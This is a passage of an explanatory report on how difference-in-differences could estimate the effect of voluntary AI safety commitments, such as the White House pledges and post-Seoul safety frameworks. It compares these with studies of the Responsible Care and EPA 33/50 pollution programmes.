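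These large samples help to measure how a month without ChatGPT affected its users, and so how harmful a delayed release is, but they can't show how a rule changes an AI company's behaviour. The GDPR study of more than 110,000 websites could measure companies' own conduct because the regulation covered so many of them. The Italian ban applied to only one developer, OpenAI, which regained access after responding to the authority's concerns. The correspondence between OpenAI and the authority would be better evidence of what the company changed than the activity of 88,022 programmers.

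## Applying the procedure to voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Eight more made the same promises that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The most detailed evidence on what followed shows how far the companies can document keeping these promises, but not whether the promises changed what they did.

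### What one round of scores can measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets zero in the text but full marks in a table. With full marks, the average would be 23%.)

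These scores can be too low, because the companies promised public evidence for only one of the eight commitments. A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may have poor security, or may just not have published anything about it. The scores can also be too high. The commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to the same US government consortium. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, compared with 89% in the 2025 transparency index.

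Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't measure the effect of the pledge. Difference-in-differences needs four averages, and this study supplies only one, the signatories' 52% after the pledge. That figure is compatible with different effects. Suppose the signatories would have scored 35% just before the pledge, so that they gained 17 points. If similar companies that didn't sign also gained 17 points, the estimated effect is zero. If those companies gained 5 points, the estimated effect is 12 points, and if they lost 5, it is 22.

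Some of the credited actions may also predate the pledge. To supplement their manual search, Wang and colleagues asked an AI search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. This is a sensible way to check whether a company does what it promised, but it credits the pledge with things the company was already doing.

Comparing early and late signatories instead would probably not isolate the effect of the commitments. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so two extra months are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

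### The missing data

An analyst would first have to score the same indicators from archived documents dated before July 2023, ideally at several dates, using each company's main model at the time. Some indicators would need to change. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist in June 2023. Scores of zero from before it existed would give no information about trends, as with mentions of the AI Act. The watermarking items are also a problem, because a company that launched its first image generator between two rounds could lose up to four of its 30 points for entering a new market.

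The analyst would also need scores for comparable developers that did not sign the White House pledge. Seven companies that had not signed it made commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They could serve as a comparison group for the roughly ten months before the summit. The scores from the end of 2024 come too late for this comparison, so the analyst would also have to score the signatories for spring 2024.

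Mistral and xAI began in 2023, so they have almost no pre-period. The other five are based in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China, where rules and customers differ from the US. Apple could serve as a comparison company until it signed in July 2024, although it had only just launched its own AI product. If all companies' scores were equally noisy, six comparison companies would contribute about 70% of the noise variance in the gap between them and 15 signatories.

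### Why companies sign

Better data would not solve the problem that companies choose whether to sign. A developer may sign because it is already improving, or because it knows it is about to. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out when parallel trends can survive such choices. Their general condition is that whatever information the companies act on must not predict how their outcomes would have changed without the treatment. What this requires depends on the information:

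| What companies base the decision on | What parallel trends then requires |
|---|---|
| Lasting traits, such as the founders' attitude to safety | Companies with different traits would have changed by the same amount on average |
| Past results, including an unusually good or bad year | A company's lead or shortfall would have lasted in full on average, instead of fading |
| The benefits and costs of signing | Neither would predict how the company's score would have changed without the pledge |
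| Anything at all, including its plans | Every company would have changed by exactly the same amount |

These conditions keep the estimate unbiased whatever rule companies use to decide, based on the information, whether to make the commitment. Under one particular rule the biases might happen to cancel even if the conditions fail, but relying on that requires knowing more about a company's decision than an analyst usually would.

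The last row is the most worrying for safety pledges. Suppose ten developers all score 40 and a pledge has no effect on anyone. Four have already written safety reports for release in the next half-year, which will raise their scores by 15 points. The other six will gain 5 points. The four sign because they know they can keep the promise, and the other six don't sign. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect of 15 − 5 = 10 points, all of it due to selection. If the two groups had identical scores in every earlier period, a pre-trend test would not detect the problem, and matching on past scores would not fix it.

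Selection on past results works differently. Ghanem and colleagues assume that a fixed share ρ of each company's lead or shortfall would carry over to the next period without the treatment, apart from new shocks. The bias is then

bias = S + (ρ − 1) × earlier gap

S is how much more the new shocks would have raised the signatories' scores than the others'. It is zero if companies act only on what has already happened. If signatories start 12 points behind after a bad year and half of that shortfall would last, the second term is (0.5 − 1) × (−12) = +6 points. If they start 10 points ahead, as in the running example, and 80% of the lead would last, it is −2 points. The White House signatories included the leading laboratories and were probably ahead, so the fading of their lead would make the pledge's estimated effect too small. Any plans already under way would push the estimate in the other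 direction, making it too large.

Ghanem and colleagues tested the formula on an American job-training programme whose effect is known from an experiment. They compared 185 trainees with 15,992 people outside the experiment. Difference-in-differences put the gain in yearly earnings at $3,621, while the experiment put it at $1,794. The pre-trend test had shown no problem, with a difference in trends of $198 and a standard error of $280. But the trainees had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group before the programme, and such gaps partly close by themselves. With S estimated from earlier data and two different estimates of ρ, the formula gives an upward bias of about $1,650 or $2,760, compared with the actual bias of $1,827.

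Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics halved the earlier gap and cut the bias to $642. For the same reason, an analyst studying a pledge could look for non-signatories with similar starting scores, although six candidates offer little choice. Estimating ρ and S would also require at least two earlier rounds of scores.

Companies may also sign for what they get in return. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which firms certified as "clean" could delay inspections and fines. An evaluation of that programme would combine the effect of the promise with the effect of lighter enforcement. If an AI pledge persuaded legislators to postpone a law for the whole industry, the comparison would miss that downside, because the delay would affect signatories and non-signatories alike.

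### When the pledge is rewritten

The White House pledge differed somewhat between its July and September 2023 signatories. The July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it could apply to a new model from a company far behind the leaders. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing two versions of the pledge.

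Developers have changed the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit much more. Zhu collected 43 versions from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from the seven developers that had revised theirs. A commitment, for this purpose, is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. A system built on Anthropic's Claude models matched each commitment to its counterpart in the next version and labelled it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. A change counted as material if it altered one of six things:

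- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strongly the text obliges them
- what they must disclose
- what follows from a result

This produced 710 coded commitments. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. That figure leaves out unchanged commitments and 173 new ones. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would be 48%. Zhu's counts for the twelve pairs imply that developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of their existing commitments at each revision, strengthened 14% and left the rest materially the same.

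Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. In the eight pairs with such an account, developers did not clearly announce 252 of 392 material changes (64%). The accounts left out 30% of the material changes entirely. For the rest of the 252, they mentioned the general class of commitment but not the particular change or its direction. Developers were less open about weakenings (70% not clearly announced) than about strengthenings (52%).

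The finding about the direction of changes is more reliable than the one about whether they were announced. Zhu reviewed many of the codes individually, but no other person coded the texts independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty, they classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, against 85% in Zhu's codes. Their agreement with Zhu on what counted as announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The headline share of weakenings also includes changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. The count gives equal weight to a looser threshold for stopping a release and a dropped reporting detail.

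These revisions don't show how developers behaved, since a company can loosen its framework without changing its practice, or ignore a framework it has left unchanged. But they do affect what a difference-in-differences study of a pledge would estimate. Suppose a framework raises a developer's safety testing by 10 points in the first half-year. The developer then rewrites it, and the effect in the second half-year is 2 points. The average of 6 points is the effect of publishing a framework that the company remains free to rewrite. That may well be the right quantity for a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary pledges, but it is not the effect of keeping the original promise for a year, which nobody observed.

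An analyst can't estimate the second quantity by dropping the developers that revised their frameworks. A developer about to miss a commitment has the strongest reason to loosen it, so the remaining developers would be those that found the commitment easy to keep. Treating the revision as a new treatment, with developers that didn't revise their frameworks as the comparison group, creates the same selection problem.

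The outcome measure has to stay fixed too. Suppose a developer promises 20 tests per release and runs 12, which is 60% compliance. It then lowers the promise to 10 tests and runs 11. Compliance rises to 110% even though the developer runs fewer tests. The analyst should score both periods against the same checklist, such as the original text. Some revisions make this difficult. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates, giving a doubling as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

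Regulation can also replace a pledge. The White House signatories said they would follow their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so a study of voluntary frameworks should end its post-period for those companies in December 2025.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Economists have used far more data to study older voluntary programmes. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and by 2000 the association had expelled no member for failing to comply.

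In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied a voluntary industry programme using the kind of outcome data that researchers studying AI pledges lack. The US government had required manufacturers to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996, and 130 of those firms were members in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared facilities with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

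They then compared how quickly firms reduced their emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points and members' rose by 1.7, an estimated difference of 9.1 points. Across four versions of the regression, the members' increase was between 7 and 11 points smaller than the non-members'.

Because the outcome is a rate of improvement, this comparison allows for members and non-members already improving at different speeds. It assumes only that the difference in speed would have stayed the same. However, the pre-period of 1987 to 1989 is too short to show whether that difference was already changing.

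King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. When they used only the years from 1990 and gave each firm its own constant, the estimate was no longer significant, because it depended on the few firms that joined or left in those years. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. And the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. That would be the spillover described earlier, in which an estimate turns negative even though the programme reduced pollution.

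Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later addressed self-selection by applying instrumental variables to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An instrumental variable affects whether a firm joins, and affects the outcome only through joining. For each plant, they used features of the parent firm's other plants, which could push the firm to join without changing pollution at that plant. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an AI laboratory, which has no separate plants that pollute independently.

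Responsible Care changed while researchers were evaluating it. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quoted a defender of the programme, who replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* used that change as its treatment and compared accidents at member and non-member facilities from 1995 to 2010. This is a narrower question than whether the whole programme worked, but the change had a clear start date and applied to every member at once. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his research with Lenox as having a direct role in improving the programme. If so, the 2000 study helped to replace the version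 of Responsible Care it had evaluated.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency ran the 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. Participants pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Unlike the codes of Responsible Care, these targets were numerical, and anyone could check them against the emissions reports. However, the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. A firm that had cut its releases from 100 tonnes in 1988 to 75 by 1991 needed to cut only another 8 tonnes to meet the first target. Counting firms that reached the target would therefore have credited the programme with cuts made before it existed, much as a compliance score for AI companies can include practices they adopted before the pledge.

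Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants between 1988 and 1995. The effect was clearest when they recorded which individual facilities took part, and smaller when they counted every facility of a participating firm as a participant. Dilution could explain the smaller effect. If participating facilities cut their releases by 10 percentage points more than others, but only half of a firm's facilities take part, the average difference across the firm is 5 percentage points.

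Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. They list Bi and Khanna's study and one from 1999 among those that found such programmes effective. Among those that found them ineffective, they list three others, two of them by Vidovic and Khanna. They treat the Responsible Care studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger as evidence that a programme can be counter-productive. The researchers in this debate had data on thousands of facilities, compulsory reporting by members and non-members, and an outcome measured in pounds of chemicals.

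The choice between firm and facility also matters for AI pledges. The White House commitments covered only new models above a certain level of power, so an analyst who scored every release by a signatory would mix covered models with exempt ones and dilute any effect. Scoring only the covered releases avoids this, but the analyst would still calculate uncertainty at the company level.
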